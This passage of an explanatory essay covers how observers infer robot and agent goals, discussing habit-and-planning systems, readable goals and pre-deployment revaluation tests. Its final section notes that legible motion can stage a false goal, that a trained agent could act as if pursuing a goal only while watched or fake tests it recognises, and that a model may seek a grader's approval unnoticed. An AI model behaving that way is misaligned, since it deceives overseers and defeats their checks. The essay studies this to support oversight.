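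Communication may not explain all of the benefit. The robots that signalled a side also did more of the work of avoiding a collision, and people may have found it easier to pass a robot that moved out of their way. Participants gave similar answers for all the methods when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going.

In a second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. They still moved more smoothly with the best passing-side method than with no signalling, although their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly. Legible motion can therefore affect what people do even if they don't notice it.

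### Agents with separate habits

Work on legibility usually assumes that the agent plans. Designers of some newer systems add habits, which can make the agent's behaviour harder to interpret but could also give designers more to show an observer.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making*, use habit formation to speed up a slow planner. A diffusion planner gradually turns random noise into a sequence of future states, which can take more than a second for one decision. Their system, Habi, trains a small network to generate actions similar to the planner's from the current state alone, using the Bayesian scheme of habitual priors and goal-directed posteriors that Han and colleagues developed for their robot. When Habi runs, the small network generates several candidate actions, typically five, and Habi takes the one with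 the highest value as estimated by a learned "critic".

Lu and colleagues compared Habi with a leading diffusion planner on a standard set of simulated tasks, running both on a laptop.

| Tasks | Planner's score | Habi's score | Planner's decisions per second | Habi's decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 83.5 | 89.2 | 7.5 | 1,330 |
| Kitchen tasks | 83.8 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 386 |
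| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 83.2 | 80.3 | 0.7 | 908 |
| Simple mazes | 163.6 | 164.5 | 2.8 | 1,533 |

Habi made decisions more than a hundred times as fast, with similar scores. The critic mattered most in the mazes with a four-legged robot, where removing it lowered the average score from 80.3 to 65.4. Habi therefore combines two accounts of habit that theorists usually treat as rivals, because it generates actions from a compressed copy of earlier behaviour and uses a stored value to select among them.

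Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, keep both controllers running. Their system, GEMS, controls simulated people in a three-dimensional home. A habitual controller searches a memory of habits for one that matches the current situation. The researchers drew these habits from a collection of 571 that they had compiled from earlier studies. A goal-directed controller uses a language model to suggest actions, imagine their results and score how well each serves the current goal. An arbiter then chooses the action with the highest total:

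$$U(a)=w\,Q(a)+(1-w)\,H(a)\qquad\qquad w=\rho\,(1-F)$$

$Q$ is the goal-directed score, $H$ is the strength of the habit, $\rho$ is the simulated person's general preference for planning, and $F$ rises with stress, mental fatigue and mental load.

Suppose an agent's goal is to prepare dinner and a phone buzzes. Chopping vegetables has a $Q$ of 0.9 and an $H$ of 0, while picking up the phone has a $Q$ of 0.2 and an $H$ of 0.8. If $\rho$ is 0.6 and $F$ is 0, chopping scores higher, at 0.54 to 0.44. If stress raises $F$ to 0.3, picking up the phone scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.38.

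Bao and colleagues asked 94 people to compare pairs of behaviour sequences and choose the more human-like one. People preferred GEMS to a version without habits. They chose GEMS over real human behaviour 43% of the time when reading descriptions and 46% of the time when watching videos, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. These results show that habits make simulated behaviour more believable, but not that GEMS reproduces the way people form or control habits.

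### Which part produced the action

An observer can't tell from either system's movements whether a habit or a plan produced them. In Habi, the planner runs only during training, so habit and planning are separate only then. GEMS could show an observer the two scores behind each choice. When the stressed agent picks up the phone, the habit score accounts for 0.46 of the 0.55 total, and without it the agent would have kept chopping.

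The answer is less clear when habit and planning favour the same action. If the agent washes its hands before cooking, both controllers may rate that action highest, and calling it "habitual" would wrongly imply that the goal made no difference. The goal-directed score comes from a language model, so it could also contain habits of its own. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, the model picked up useless keys even though it had no separate habit memory. Other designs, such as Han and colleagues' robot, blend habit and planning, so a designer could report how much weight each received but not which one produced the action.

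### Readable goals and actual behaviour

If an agent's goal is written in a form people can read, they seem not to need to infer it. The planning programs that Persiani and Hellström used take goals written in a logical language called PDDL. Each goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. For example, the goal might be that the red block is on the blue block and the robot's hand is empty. The programs search for a sequence of actions that makes these facts true, so the stated goal determines where a successful plan ends.

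Even a goal that people can read doesn't determine everything the agent does to reach it. "The red block is on the blue block" leaves out the penalty for long plans and the bonus for legible ones, though both affect which plan the program chooses. A plan six times as long as necessary would puzzle an observer who had read only the goal. Designers would also need to publish the penalties and bonuses in a form that people can check. That may be difficult, given how often people misjudged rules written in temporal logic.

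The gap is larger in agents that also have habits. Each simulated person in GEMS had a goal stated in plain English, yet about 41% of their actions came from the habitual controller. This rose to 53% when they started with high stress, fatigue or mental load. These percentages depend on how Bao and colleagues set up the arbiter, so they aren't estimates of how habitual people are. But they show that an agent with a readable goal can still take about half of its actions for another reason. An agent that learns its goals in training could differ even more from its description, like the language models that drifted from their instructions.

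### Three design proposals

Agents could report which controller produced each action. This proposal is an inference from GEMS and the theories of habit; Bao and colleagues built the controllers to make behaviour more human-like, not to explain it. Such a report would help the observer in the earlier junction example, who allowed for habit and gave goal A a probability of only 0.64 after a left turn. That probability would rise to 0.9 if the agent reported that it had planned the turn, and fall to 0.5 if it reported a habit, since the turn would be no evidence about the goal.

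In a user study described in Persiani and Hellström's work on the mirror agent, participants guessed a robot's goal much sooner when it announced the most informative steps of its plan first than when it announced the steps in forward or reverse order. A short, well-chosen report can therefore help people recognize an agent's goal, at least when the report is true. A record of every arbiter score would be more complete, but few people could read it while the agent was acting.

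Designers could also run revaluation tests before deployment. These tests come from animal research, and Højmark and colleagues have used something similar on language models. The suggestion to make them a routine check for agents such as Habi is an inference. The usual benchmarks can't replace revaluation tests, because benchmarks test an agent on the same rewards it learned from.

A tester could move the goal of a maze after training Habi, give it the new location and leave its networks unchanged. The theories predict that Habi would head for the old goal, because its proposed actions and its critic reflect the old rewards. Even the original planner might fail if it ranks plans by values learned from old data. The tester should also block a familiar route and improve an option that the agent used to ignore, because an agent with a successor representation can pass the first test and fail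 these two.

An agent that adjusts correctly in 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, and the tests provide little evidence about kinds of change that nobody tried. Agents such as GEMS also need testing under strain, because their habits gain influence when $F$ is high.

The third proposal is to match the agent's planning to what observers assume, and it comes more directly from the robotics sources. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the observer's expected cost from demonstrations, or letting people get used to the robot. Their early results indicate that familiarity helps, but much less when the robot moves unnaturally. Extending the proposal to habits is an inference. People tend to expect others to take a new shortcut, so an agent that misses shortcuts out of habit will mislead them unless it plans more or warns them.

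Matching can also make an agent perform worse. In an example from Persiani and Hellström's work on plans, a rescue robot knows about obstacles that don't appear on its commander's map. The route that is most legible given the commander's map takes the robot over some of those obstacles. Updating the map would probably be better, so that the sensible route also looks sensible to the commander.

### Staged signals and missing goals

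The formula for legible motion works equally well for signalling a false goal. In the bottle example, the robot could swing right until the observer gave the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.82, then turn and take the left one. The deception would lengthen the reach from 10 cm to about 12 cm. Persiani and Hellström cite planners that can make a goal clearer or more obscure, including one designed to inform friendly observers while misleading hostile ones. Faria and colleagues warn that legible behaviour can help opponents, and suggest that a hunter should sometimes stop signalling.

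This objection matters more for an agent that has learned its goals than for one whose designers set the goal and the signalling rule, as in the experiments with robot arms. An agent rewarded in training whenever observers name the intended goal could learn to look as if it is pursuing that goal while they are watching. Revaluation tests offer some protection because they check how the agent responds to a change, though an agent that recognises the test could fake that response too.

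Honest signals can still fail if the agent has the wrong model of its observer. HERB's observers expected different movements, and people in the hallway needed to know something other than the robot's destination. An observer may also miss part of the behaviour. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) has the agent consider how likely the observer is to see each step when it chooses a route. But the agent then needs to know that probability as well as how the observer reasons.

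Another difficulty is that legibility depends on which other goals the observer has in mind. Dragan and Srinivasa's main experiment used two objects, and the planning tests used four goals. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares the inferred goal with the alternative most easily confused with it, but that alternative must still be on the list of candidate goals.

Suppose the observer notices a third bottle that the robot hasn't taken into account, about 4 cm further to the right and also 10 cm from the robot's starting position. The swing to the right now brings the hand closer to the third bottle than to the intended one. The observer gives the intended bottle a probability of about 0.35, compared with 0.46 for a straight reach, so the "legible" movement is now more misleading than the straight one.

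A designer can usually list the objects a robot arm could reach for, but the possible goals of a language model are much harder to list, and some may not occur to an observer. An observer who never considers that a model might be seeking a grader's approval will take its behaviour as evidence of some other goal, even when approval-seeking fits that behaviour best.
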